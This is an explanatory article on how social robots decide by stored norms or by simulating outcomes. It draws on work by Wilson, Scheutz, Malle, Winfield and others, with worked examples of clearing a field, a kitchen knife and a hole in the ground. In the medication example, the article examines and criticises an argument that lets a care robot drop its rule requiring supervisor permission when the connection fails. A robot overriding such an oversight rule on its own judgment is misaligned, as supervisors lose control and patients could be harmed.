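# Combining norm-based and simulation-based reasoning in robots

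## What do norm-based and simulation-based reasoning mean in a robot, and what are they judged by?

Norm-based reasoning and simulation-based reasoning are two ways for a robot working among people to choose what to do. A robot that reasons by norms stores statements about what one must, may or must not do under certain conditions, and it acts on those whose conditions match its situation. A robot that reasons by simulation predicts the result of each available action and chooses based on those predictions. Engineers have built robots of both kinds, and a few that combine the two.

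In a short position paper, *Relational Enhancement*, Wilson, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) of Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Lab argued for combining norms and simulation. They argued that a robot colleague has to finish its work, keep up a good working relationship with its human partner, and treat the people around the team decently. They thought each approach had strengths and weaknesses in serving these ends, and that a robot would ultimately need both.

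### How a robot's control is arranged

A cognitive architecture is the fixed arrangement of components a robot uses to decide what to do. *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (2025) lists the categories an earlier review used to compare many architectures: perception, attention, action selection, learning, memory, reasoning and meta-reasoning. Meta-reasoning here means that the robot can detect a gap in its own knowledge and start to fill it. Memory usually has a short-term part for the current task and a long-term part for skills, facts and past episodes.

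The Tufts group uses an architecture called DIARC, which has components for vision, navigation, action planning and language. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) follows a request through it. Someone in a kitchen asks the robot for something to cut a tomato with. The language components turn the sentence into a goal, and the goal manager turns the goal into a script for finding a suitable object, picking it up and bringing it. Each step then breaks down into smaller ones.

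Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) point out in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that most robot controllers divide up the work in this way and fit the same three-level description. The top level sets long-term goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level turns the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns the tasks into motor actions, such as raising the arm and turning the wrist joint. They admit that this description leaves out much about any particular robot, but it helps to show where a decision can go wrong.

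A delivery can be a bad idea because nobody should disturb room 221 today, or the robot can carry out a good idea badly by swinging the door into someone on the other side. Norms and predictions can both apply to any of the three levels. Vanderelst and Winfield want the robot to be able to predict the results of delivering the package, opening the door and making the motions that open it. Goals and tasks affect the world only through the motions they lead to, so a robot that traces a goal down to its motions can predict the harm the goal would cause.

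### Norms

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that one another follow it.

The second condition separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so it is just a widespread preference. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. Wilson and colleagues define a norm more loosely, as a common pattern of behaviour in a social environment that guides people and lets others predict what they will do. Milk in coffee nearly fits this definition. The stricter definition seems better for a robot, because a robot that treated every common pattern as a norm would impose common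 preferences on people who don't share them.

The robot stores a representation of the norm, a record that links an action and a context to a status, usually obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In a kitchen, for example, a robot must warn a person before it comes up behind them with a knife (obligatory), may talk loudly (permitted) and must not hold the knife out blade first (forbidden).

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, makes finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five traditional statuses, adding "omissible" for what one may leave undone and "optional" for what one may either do or leave undone. The extra terms are useful because whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so knowing that a robot may help someone doesn't tell us whether it may also choose not to.

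Context is an important part of the definition. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020), a humanoid robot called Pepper visited ten places on a university campus and asked a human partner which of its actions were permissible in each. From the answers, Pepper learned that it may talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a library, classroom, office or bathroom. The experimenter supplied those answers, so the study shows how a robot can learn norms but provides little evidence of what most people think of loud robots in offices.

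A robot in a single home can be subject to different kinds of norms. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares its rooms with a person who moves around and makes messes. Some of the messes can damage the robot and some can injure the person. The robot has a duty, a safety norm, a moral norm and a social norm, each with a weight for its importance, because the robot cannot always satisfy all four.

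### Internal models, simulation and utility

An internal model is the robot's runnable representation of itself, the people near it and its surroundings. A simulation is one run of that model. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes the model as a simulator, inside the robot, of the robot itself and whatever it currently perceives. The robot can use it to test "what if" questions about its next action before committing to it.

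A kitchen robot's internal model might contain its own arm, the dishwasher and the person standing at the sink. The robot could simulate lowering the dishwasher door and the person stepping back, and find that the person would trip.

Vanderelst and Winfield divide such a model into three: one of the robot's own controller, one of the human and one of the physical world. The simulation can be crude, treating everybody as an object moving along a simple path, or it can use a full physics simulator. They expect the human to be the hardest part to model, but think the model only has to be good enough for the robot's job. A shopping assistant needs to predict when a customer would welcome an approach, and a lifting robot in a hospital needs to estimate whether the patient is comfortable. This is reasonable for a narrow job, but less reassuring for a robot that has to predict whether a colleague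 will feel slighted, which is the kind of prediction Wilson and colleagues have in mind.

To choose an action, the robot must also compare the outcomes it predicts. A common way is to give each outcome a utility, a number for how desirable it is. If a vacuum cleaner gives a clean hall a utility of 10 and waking the baby a utility of −50, and it predicts that vacuuming now would wake the baby, it will leave the hall until later.

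Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe an example implemented on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. A component called a consequence engine simulated every available action and recorded the outcomes. The robot then scored each action by a weighted sum that took into account how close the action would bring the robot to its goal, whether it would put the robot in danger, whether any of the "humans" in the experiment would be in danger, and how near the robot would come to them. The robot chose the action with the highest score.

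Simulating outcomes and maximising utility are separate steps, and a robot can do either without the other. It could simulate every option and reject those whose outcomes break a rule, without assigning any utilities. It could also look up fixed utilities for its actions and never simulate at all. Wilson and colleagues also separate the two. They treat utility maximisation as its own approach, common in existing robots, and present norms and simulation as complements to it.

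### Belief-desire-intention agents

Some robots reason with explicit rules that use everyday terms for mental states. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps separate records of what it treats as true (beliefs), what it is meant to bring about (desires) and which plans it has committed to (intentions). The program checks its desires against its beliefs, and only those that seem achievable become intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who saw humans as planning agents, and to Rao and Georgeff, who defined the three notions in formal logic.

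*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives the example of a household robot told to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot cannot open the dishwasher with its hands full, so it leaves the cups on the table and opens the dishwasher first. In this system, a plan has a trigger (here, the request), a condition that the robot's beliefs must satisfy, and a list of steps.

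The user in this story expected the robot to go straight to the cups and may well wonder what it is doing. A BDI robot has an answer stored in a form that people can read. In an online questionnaire about such scenes, Wang and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to rate possible explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the circumstances behind the robot's choice averaged 4.38, and those that only named an action averaged 1.53. The volunteers only read stories about a robot, but their ratings suggest why designers who want a robot to explain itself like this format.

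A BDI plan looks much like a norm, since both have a condition and something to do when the condition holds. But a plan describes how to reach a goal, while a norm determines whether the robot ought to do the thing, so a BDI agent can have good plans without having any norms.

### The three criteria of Relational Enhancement

To compare ways of deciding, we need to know what a good decision would achieve. Wilson and colleagues have a framework, "Relational Enhancement", for evaluating and designing long-term work between humans and robots. They complain that evaluators usually judge how well a robot did a single task. A robot that works beside the same person for months also affects that person, as well as people who never asked to work with it. Wilson and colleagues therefore propose three criteria.

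Efficiency is how productively and economically the team does the task with the time, labour and materials it has. It can mostly be measured by timing the task.

Solidarity is how well a team works towards goals that its members share and understand, with each member taking account of the others' interests and abilities. For example, giving an injured teammate special attention or encouragement can slow the work now but help the team much more later, when the teammate recovers and returns more loyal and driven. A team can also lose solidarity without any visible effect on today's task and suffer for it over the following months.

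Prosocial concern is a team's regard for people outside it whom its work affects. Wilson and colleagues illustrate it with a human and a robot giving medical help to an injured woman. The pair must stabilise her and move her into a vehicle bound for the hospital. As they get ready to move her, she yelps in pain and starts to cry, and her family and neighbours insist that they stop. Moving her quickly would be efficient, and the two rescuers may fully agree on doing so. Wilson and colleagues hold that the work will still go best, on this visit and later ones in the same neighbourhood, if the team can respond to the patient and her family in a socially appropriate way.

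They do not claim that the list is complete. They still consider trust and "fluency" (how smoothly partners mesh their actions) useful terms, and they fold some of this earlier work into solidarity. The three criteria widen the scope from the task to the team and the wider community, and from the next few minutes to the next few years.

Solidarity and prosocial concern are difficult to use as tests for two reasons. Neither has a scale, although solidarity is described as a measure, so a claim that one robot shows more of either than another rests on judgement. The definition of prosocial concern also includes "respect for social norms", so a robot that follows norms earns some credit on this criterion whether or not the people outside the team are better off.

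### Walter, Oscar and the orange balls

Wilson and colleagues try out the criteria on a deliberately simple job. Two workers have to clear white and orange balls from a football field. Walter is responsible for putting the white balls in one bin, and Oscar for putting the orange balls in another. The job is done when no balls are left on the field. The workers don't have to take the best possible route, but faster is better, and they have a deadline because another team is due on the field.

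Walter finishes first. An orange ball is close by, and Oscar is at the far end of the field. Should Walter pick up the ball?

In the first version of the story, Walter and Oscar are both human workers, and the case hardly seems a puzzle. No rule forbids Walter from helping, he has nothing else to do, and some people would think him rude if he just watched. In terms of norms, helping is permitted, and good manners make it almost obligatory. The second version changes only Walter, who is now a fast and efficient ball-scooping robot, and it is no longer obvious that the same unwritten contract applies.

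Walter is quick, idle and near the ball, so having it help looks efficient. But its help is only useful if it puts the ball in the right bin. So far it has put every ball in the white bin, and it may not know that orange balls go in the other one.

Solidarity is harder, because it can support opposite behaviours. Walter could win Oscar's trust by showing that it can handle orange balls properly. It could also win his trust by doing only what it is told, which is a valuable trait in a machine that may one day work next to something dangerous. Oscar's dignity matters too. If Walter finishes its own share and then starts on his, he may feel slow, incompetent or even useless.

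Prosocial concern extends to the team that is waiting to play. If the field can be cleared in time only with Walter's help, concern for those players is a reason for it to help. But Wilson and colleagues wonder whether any onlookers would see the help as violating their community's expectations about how a robot should assist a human.

So the answer depends on facts beyond the ball itself, such as when the players arrive. If they are not due for an hour, Walter's help saves a few minutes that nobody needs, and Oscar's pride in finishing his own share is a decent reason to leave him to it. If they are already walking onto the grass, efficiency and prosocial concern both favour helping and seem to outweigh Oscar's pride, especially as he may be embarrassed at holding everyone up. Walter could also ask first, which would take a moment and give Oscar a say.

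Wilson and colleagues sketch how a robot might handle this situation with norms and with simulation, and they propose a hybrid. They implement none of this on a robot or in software, and the feelings they ascribe to Oscar and the other team are their own guesses about how people would react. They are also inconsistent about what the hybrid should contain. In the body of the paper they want to combine simulation with norms and utility, but in the conclusion they recommend "a hybrid of utility and social norms" and leave out simulation.

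## How does a robot decide by norms?

A robot that decides by norms recognises the situation it is in, compares that situation with the conditions of its stored norms, and activates the norms that match. It then picks an action that fits the active norms, or drops one it was about to take that doesn't fit. If someone asks why, it can give the norm as its reason. For example, a delivery robot that enters a library would recognise the library, activate a norm of keeping quiet, and whisper its message. If the recipient asked why it was whispering, it could cite that norm.

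This picture owes a lot to research on people. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, one of the three people behind Relational Enhancement, divided human moral competence into four parts and asked how to give each to a machine. The parts are a system of norms with the language to talk about them, moral cognition and affect (judging what people do and reacting to it emotionally), moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they counted moral vocabulary as a separate fifth part and suggested that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and open to blame, if it seems to have norms, the vocabulary and at least one of the other three.

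Most of the engineering work has focused on norms and action. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that people learn norms flexibly, store them in an organised structure, activate them according to context and keep updating them. A robot would need some version of each ability.

### Recognising the context

For Malle and colleagues, the context includes the room, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the robot's own role. They describe two ways for a robot to get from this context to a set of norms.

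The robot could gather features until one context becomes likely, and then activate all the norms for that context. Rows of seats, a lectern and a person speaking make a lecture likely, so the robot would activate its lecture norms. Alternatively, each feature could activate its own norms, without the robot ever deciding what the context is. A person giving a speech would activate a norm against interrupting, and someone else's phone would activate a norm against touching it. This second method relies on the features of a lecture usually occurring together. It should work better for a birthday party in a lecture hall, where no single label fits, but it could miss a norm that depends on the occasion as a whole.

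A robot has to recognise relations as well as objects. It may see a knife and a chef but not recognise that the chef has her back turned and doesn't know the robot is coming. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that the software of the time could not recognise the relations that define a context. They recommended putting robots in places with few contexts, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria, where designers can list the signs that identify each one. The robot could also use its norms to help recognise the context. If a few objects activate norms that usually occur together in one context, the robot can make a good guess about where it is and knows what to look for next.

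### What a stored norm contains

Malle and colleagues write a norm as a relation D(A, C) between an action A and a context C, where D is the norm's status. They prefer this to "if C, then D(A)" because if-then statements in standard logic have awkward properties. Such a statement is true whenever its condition is false, so "if I am in a library, I must shout" would count as true for a robot that is not in a library.

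D is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means an action is forbidden, 0.5 means it is optional and 1 means it is required. Values in between can represent weaker demands, since English speakers distinguish frowning upon an action from forbidding it, and suggesting an action from requiring it. A confidence interval around the number can represent how widely the community follows the norm. In the group's early studies of everyday scenes, the prevalence of the top eight norms ranged from 94% to 21%. A robot that gave all eight the same force would insist on some norms that few people had thought of.

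### Three norms for clearing a field

Wilson and colleagues wrote three norms for Walter, a ball-scooping robot that has finished its share while Oscar still has orange balls to collect. They describe the method as a form of case-based reasoning, in which the robot selects an action or script whose trigger conditions match the situation.

All three norms share the following conditions, where R is the robot and α is the action of clearing Oscar's ball:

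- The robot has nothing else to do: its queue of pending actions is empty, or Q_R = ∅.
- The robot is capable of the action: Req(α) − Cap(R) = ∅.
- Nobody else is doing it: ∀x ¬doing(x, α).

The capability condition takes the abilities an action requires and removes those the robot has. The remainder must be empty for the robot to be capable of the action, as it is when clearing a ball requires seeing orange and scooping and Walter can do both. Wilson and colleagues print "≠ ∅" here, which contradicts their own description of the condition, "Robot is capable of doing other task". As printed, Walter would offer to help only with jobs it was unable to do.

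Each norm then adds conditions of its own.

| Norm | Further conditions | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Request permission | It has no obligation to help: ¬O do(R, α). It is desirable to increase the human's trust in it: D increase(trust(H, R)). | Asks, and clears the ball if the human agrees |
| Subordinate assistance | The expected cost of failing at the task x is below a limit: E[failed(x)] < θ. The robot is the human's subordinate: subordinate(R, H). | Clears the ball without asking |
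| Respect a reservation | The current task t uses a resource: σ ∈ Req(t). Someone else has a reservation: has(other, ρ). The reservation needs the same resource: σ ∈ Req(ρ). The task will overrun: completionTime(t) > startTime(ρ). The extra action will finish in time: completionTime(α) ≤ startTime(ρ). | Takes the extra action |

The D in the permission norm means "desired" and is unrelated to the 0-to-1 scale. In the last reservation condition, the table has "≤" as a correction to the ">" that Wilson and colleagues print. They describe the condition as "Other action will complete in time", but with ">" Walter would help only when it was too late to do any good.

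Another problem with this condition is that, if α means clearing one ball, Walter can finish α before the players arrive and still leave nine balls on the grass. The test should be whether the whole task will finish in time if Walter helps. Wilson and colleagues seem to intend this, since they want the robot to act if its help is likely to free the field in time. Even this norm therefore requires Walter to make a small forecast.

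Wilson and colleagues expect the permission norm to bring benefits over time. When Walter asks, Oscar can explain that he wants the exercise, or that Walter must take care not to scuff the orange balls. He could also give standing permission, so Walter wouldn't have to ask again. By asking, Walter could also earn enough trust to be given a more dangerous job, such as one in which the red balls are food and the yellow ones turn into poisonous gas when touched.

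Under the subordinate norm, the job gets finished sooner and Oscar is free for other work. Wilson and colleagues see a risk that bystanders will be troubled if Oscar orders his helper about in a demeaning way, even as a joke.

But the norms can conflict. Suppose that Walter is Oscar's subordinate, the job is trivial and more trust would be welcome. Walter then seems to have one norm for asking first and another for helping without asking. Arguably, the subordinate norm obliges Walter to help, and the permission norm then no longer applies because it requires that there be no such obligation. That works only if Walter considers the subordinate norm first, and Wilson and colleagues don't specify an order. They say only that the robot may prefer an action that corresponds to a norm. The 0-to-1 scale could settle such a case by letting Walter follow the stronger demand, and a planner can weigh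 competing norms over a whole course of action.

### Choosing an action and vetoing one

Malle and colleagues give each type of norm a different role in the robot's planning. A prescription creates a goal, and the strength of the demand sets the goal's priority. A permission confirms a goal that the robot already has. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a forbidden action or consequence.

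Ideally, the robot would compare every step of every possible plan with every norm it has, but the number of comparisons would be unmanageable. Malle and colleagues suggest starting from the short list of things the robot ought to do in the present context. If a proposed goal isn't on the list, the robot can question it, for example by saying that the goal is not among its duties.

Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, describe a veto that they began to build into DIARC, the Tufts group's architecture. Whenever the robot starts a script, the component that executes it receives a list of impermissible actions, which can vary with the context. The component checks each action in the script against the list. If it finds a match, it looks for a permissible alternative, and it may ask the task planner for an entirely new plan. If it finds no alternative and the robot has a moral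 reasoner, it consults the reasoner about whether leaving the action undone would be worse than doing it. The script fails unless the reasoner overrides the veto.

Norms also let designers list impermissible states. It is easier to tell a care robot never to let the patient become dehydrated than to list every way that could happen. But the robot must then work out whether a state it is aiming for implies a forbidden one, and this reasoning may never end unless something stops it. Wen (2021), in *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition*, reports that DIARC checked only whether an action or the states it would immediately bring about were forbidden, so it would have missed a harm that came two steps later.

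Scheutz and Malle's example of a hard case is a robot looking after a largely immobile patient at home. The patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any, and the connection is down. In deontic logic, with O for "it is obligatory that", the robot has two norms:

- If it has no permission, O(not give the medication).
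- If the patient is in pain, O(give the medication).

Both conditions hold, so the robot derives both obligations, but it cannot fulfil both. Although it has represented its norms correctly, they don't determine what it should do.

Scheutz and Malle resolve the conflict with Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot cannot reach the supervisor, so it cannot have a duty to obtain permission. They argue that it may then drop the rule against giving medication without permission, and record this reasoning to justify itself afterwards. But this doesn't follow, because the robot can easily keep the rule by leaving the medication in the cupboard. The principle therefore gives it no reason to drop that rule rather than the duty to relieve pain. In the story the medication is harmless and giving it seems right, but the same argument would let the robot give a dangerous drug because its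 connection to the supervisor was broken.

A record of the reasoning is valuable whatever the robot decides. DIARC's executing component stores a trace of each script, including where it looked for alternatives and where the moral reasoner proposed an override. A supervisor who asks why the patient got the medication could then learn which rule the robot broke and what it judged more important. The trace alone is not enough for Scheutz and Malle, who also want the robot to explain this in language that people find acceptable.

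### The knife in the kitchen

Sarathy and colleagues show how several of these steps might work together in DIARC, using the kitchen request for something to cut a tomato with.

To find a suitable object, the robot uses rules about affordances, the uses an object offers in a given context. One rule is that if an object has a sharp edge and the robot is in a kitchen, the object is something to cut with. The rule has an uncertainty interval of [0.8, 1]. The lower number measures how strongly the evidence supports the rule, and the difference between the two numbers measures how much remains unknown. An interval of [1, 1] would mean the rule is certain, and [0, 1] would mean complete ignorance.

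The robot assigns 0.95 to the knife having a sharp edge and 1.0 to being in a kitchen. Multiplying these by the rule's 0.8 gives 0.76, so the conclusion that the robot can cut with the knife gets the interval [0.76, 1]. This way of handling uncertainty, Dempster-Shafer theory, distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The remaining 0.24 represents a lack of evidence, not a 24% chance that the knife is useless.

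Similar rules govern the grip. The robot should normally hold the knife by the blade, so that the handle points towards the other person, but it may take the handle if the blade is dirty. In the example the blade is dirty, and the robot takes the handle.

Before it sets off, the robot checks whether its plan is acceptable. It has no stored case of someone approaching a person with a knife in a kitchen, so it looks for analogies. A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine compares the plan with remembered scenes and scores how well their structures match, even if the objects differ. The robot has three such scenes:

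- Someone comes up behind a person without warning and hits them with a baseball bat (0.4465).
- Someone surprises a person from behind with a bouquet of flowers (0.4285).
- Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns the people nearby while passing behind them (0.2910).

The robot judges its plan by the closest match. At first this is the attack with the bat, which is morally unacceptable, so the robot modifies its plan and checks again. When it adds a spoken warning before it approaches, the closest match becomes the saucepan scene, in which nobody did anything wrong, so the robot can go ahead. If it ran out of modifications without finding an acceptable plan, it would report an error.

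This method is attractive because nobody has to write a norm about warning people before approaching them with a knife; the robot gets the same result from a case about a saucepan. But the first verdict rests on a margin of 0.018. If a slightly different description of the kitchen had made the flower scene rank first, the robot would have judged its plan acceptable and walked up silently behind someone while holding a knife. It would make sense for the robot to consider all three scenes, or to rely on a harmless scene only if it ranks first by a clear margin. Sarathy and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept in a position paper, and they don't explain how the robot comes up with the warning.

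### SONAR: norms in conversation

People have tried out a more complete norm-based robot in conversation. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes an architecture that combines a belief-desire-intention agent with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. For example, two metres can be a "low" distance to degree 0.8 and a "medium" one to degree 0.2. Fuzzy logic suits norms because people tend to state them without numbers, as in "don't stand too close".

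SONAR has three kinds of rules. Social interpretation rules turn measurements into a social context. For example, if the distance is low, the situation is very likely personal. Prohibition and obligation rules specify what the robot must or must not do in that context. For instance, it must greet a person at a social distance whom it has not greeted yet, and it must not start a topic before the greeting. Behaviour qualification rules specify how the robot performs an action, such as using a low voice in a personal situation.

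Separate programs handle the camera, speech and posture. Another program collects their data every 0.2 seconds and passes beliefs to the belief-desire-intention agent, which decides what to do.

To test the design, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad had 25 adults talk to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, once when it ran with SONAR's norms and once when it ran as a plain chatbot with the same language model. The participants greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat and played the captain, told it a real or invented secret, showed interest in an object and said goodbye. The success rate is the share of participants with whom the robot did the right thing at the right time. Accuracy also counts the times when it did the expected thing at the wrong moment.

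| Task | Success rate | Accuracy | Times at the wrong moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Deferring to the captain | 100% | 69% | 11 |
| Responding to a secret | 72% | 68% | 9 |
| Noticing interest in an object | 52% | 26% | 26 |
| Saying goodbye | 64% | 57% | 3 |
| Average | 77% | 63% | |

Many of these errors came from misreading the context, not from the norms themselves. When the robot talks to a captain, it should salute, use formal language and say "Sir". It took a visible captain's hat to mean that a captain was present. The hat lay on the table before anybody put it on, so the robot sometimes saw it and began deferring to a person who was not playing the captain yet. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad suggest changing the rule to require that somebody be wearing the hat.

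The robot handled secrets better than the table suggests. Five participants never told one, and the robot responded properly to 18 of the 20 who did. It was much worse at noticing what people were interested in. It had to follow their gaze with a low-quality camera, and it often started talking about an object at the wrong time, or about the wrong object.

The participants still preferred the robot with norms. They rated it as more sociable and considerate, and the largest difference was in how appropriate they found its behaviour. They rated it significantly better on 21 of about 65 questions. It took 1.87 seconds on average to reply, compared with 1.53 for the chatbot, but nobody mentioned the delay. According to the paper's abstract, participants also trusted it more, but the detailed results show no significant difference in trust.

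It is hard to say how much of this preference is due to norms. SONAR also made the robot ask questions, bring up topics and move more, while the chatbot only replied. Eight of the 23 participants who noticed a difference said that the chatbot was more passive. A fairer comparison would use a robot that is equally active but has no norms. The participants also rated the SONAR version as better at interpreting their speech, although it was an extension of the chatbot and used the same language model. Some of the ratings may therefore reflect a good overall impression of the robot.

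### Learning norms

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested learning in simulation rather than in the experiment with people. The simulated robot already had rules such as "keep a medium distance in sociable situations", but no information about what people in its society meant by "medium".

SONAR represents a word like "medium" as a trapezoid over the possible values. The flat top covers the distances that are fully "medium", and the sloping sides cover those that are partly "medium". After collecting a batch of 10 or 40 observations of people in one type of situation, the robot moves the centre of the top towards the average distance they keep and adjusts the width to how much that distance varies.

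The researchers invented two societies, one of which kept slightly larger distances, and gave the robot 1,000 simulated interactions per run. With batches of 10, its error in estimating the centres averaged 7.21 over the whole run in both societies, but only about 0.3 over the last 200 interactions. When the robot misidentified the situation in a fifth of the cases, the error over those last 200 interactions hardly changed, at 0.31 in one society and 0.35 in the other. The estimates of the widths were less stable.

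The robot can learn the local meaning of a word in a norm from little data, at least when the data come from a simulation built on the rules the robot already has. It didn't learn any new norms. Its method also measures only what people do. If everyone in an office stands two metres apart because of the furniture, the robot would learn two metres as the proper distance, even if no one would mind it coming closer.

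In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle explains that children first notice regularities in behaviour and then watch what happens when somebody departs from them. A severe response indicates a strict rule, while a mild one or none indicates a convenience. Children also learn norms by being told, shown or ordered, which is necessary for norms against doing something because there is no behaviour to observe. Malle thought that robots could use both methods, but that judging the strength of people's reactions would be harder than spotting regularities. Unless it spent years in a family home, he suggested, a robot would have to learn from film and television, with humans helping it to categorise what it saw.

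Malle later proposed starting from the norms of a particular community. Researchers would identify these norms by experiment and put them into the robot, which would then improve them by interacting with people.

### Missing norms and rigid wording

However it learns, a robot will meet situations for which it has no norm. Malle speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language. A robot with a narrow job needs considerably fewer norms. One in a home for the elderly, for example, doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten, but it may still meet a situation its norms don't cover when a grandchild visits.

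When no norm covers an action, the robot needs a default. If it has a list of impermissible actions, anything missing from the list is allowed, so a forgotten prohibition can lead to harm. If it has a list of duties and asks about everything else, a forgotten duty leads only to a question. The second default seems safer for a robot that handles knives or drugs, but the questions could be maddening from one that clears the table. A third option is to reason by analogy with remembered cases, though how well this works depends on which cases the robot remembers.

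Even when a robot has a relevant norm, the norm may be badly worded. Under the reservation norm, Walter should help if the field would otherwise not be clear by the start of the other team's booking. Wilson and colleagues note that if the team is running late, Walter could wait until the players begin to arrive. The norm is meant to keep the players from having to wait, but its formal condition mentions only the booked time, so Walter would step in anyway and take away Oscar's chance to finish his own share. Replacing the booked time with the arrival time would still leave problem cases, since only the coach may have arrived, or the players may be happy to warm up on the sidelines.

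Fuzzy terms keep the robot from treating 1.99 metres and 2.01 metres as completely different situations, but they wouldn't have stopped it from taking a hat on a table as a sign that a captain was there. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad concede that real situations may call for many cues, including people's words, tone of voice and posture, and that nobody can write rules by hand for every case.

### Adding social roles

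To address the limits of norms, Wen would also give the robot a representation of social roles. She draws on Confucian role ethics, in which duties arise from people's relationships. The robot would decide whether to take an action by checking whether it is benevolent given the robot's role towards each person affected.

Wilson and colleagues already make one norm depend on a role, since the subordinate norm applies only if the robot is the human's subordinate. Roles would matter more in Wen's model. If Walter were Oscar's assistant, it would have a reason to pick up the orange ball, but if it were training Oscar for the job, it would have a reason to leave the ball alone and let him learn. The field, the ball and the deadline are the same in both cases, so a designer who considered only those would miss the difference.

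Roles also affect what people mean. When a restaurant customer asks a robot waiter "Could I have some water?", the robot should treat the question as a request and bring water, not just answer "yes". Wen and her colleagues have worked on robots that learn such politeness norms along with the roles that activate them.

This could help with missing norms, because a robot that knows it is someone's carer can reason from that role when no specific rule applies. But the robot must recognise the role correctly, and SONAR's trouble with the captain was a mistake in recognising a role. Wen's model was also at an early stage. When she set it out in a three-page proposal, she was still developing the representations of roles and relationships, and planned to develop the algorithms for judging actions afterwards.

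## How does a robot decide by simulating what would happen?

A robot must have its norms and roles before it meets a situation, but it can also work out what to do on the spot by trying each action in an internal model first.

This method resembles the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow's simulation theory of cognition, which proposes that thinking uses the same brain processes as acting and perceiving. In this account, someone who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a door simulates lifting and turning it without actually moving. Associations in the brain then produce what the person would see and feel, which prompts the next imagined movement.

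Vanderelst and Winfield were inspired by this theory when they designed their robot. They contrast it with the logic-based systems that dominated robot ethics, which check statements about an action against a set of rules. But they concede that cognitive science hasn't worked out what the brain computes when it simulates, so they designed their simulator around what a robot would need. The theory isn't evidence that the idea works in a robot.

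### The loop

A simulating robot generates candidate actions, runs each one in its internal model, evaluates the predicted outcomes and takes the action with the best one. It then repeats the process from where it and everyone else are now.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains this loop with an example in which a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground. For each of the robot's four possible actions, the consequence engine predicts what would happen to the robot and the woman, and an evaluator scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

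| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole and the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |

A robot that cared only about its own safety would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues give it a rule that makes it turn right:

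- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, choose the action that leaves the human in the least danger.

The first part of the rule covers hopeless cases as well as harmless ones. If the woman were going to fall into the hole no matter what the robot did, all four of her scores would be 10, and the robot would look after itself. The second part puts no limit on what the robot may sacrifice, so the robot would throw itself into the hole to reduce the danger to her from 10 to 9.

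*How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) also describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score, which would be a different rule. Both rules lead to the same action in this example, because turning right totals 8 and the other actions total 10 or 20. But if a rescue gave the robot a score of 10 and the woman a score of 4, the total would be 14, and a robot using the combined score would let her fall.

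The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's normal controller, which can work without it. The engine's simulator runs an exact copy of that controller, so the simulated robot should react to an obstacle as the real one would. The engine goes through all the actions before it passes any result to the controller.

A robot could also make predictions without a simulator. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of their work, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe prediction by association, in which the robot stores which outcomes go with which actions. A lookup table or a neural network could hold these associations, and using them would take less computing power than running a simulation. But a table of past deliveries to room 221 won't help when somebody leaves a ladder in the doorway for the first time. A robot that can put the ladder into its simulator can still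 predict the collision. A major advantage of simulation is that designers don't have to list every hazard beforehand.

Vanderelst and Winfield also suggest using the evaluation to generate better candidate actions. If the robot predicts that opening a door would hit someone, it could add "warn them first, then open the door" to its list. The kitchen robot that had to approach a person with a knife needed a step like this to come up with its warning.

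### Rescuing one robot, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the consequence engine with e-pucks, the small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Isaac Asimov, had the engine. Robot H stood in for a human. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A knew where the hole was, but H could not detect it. A tracking system gave A both robots' positions and headings.

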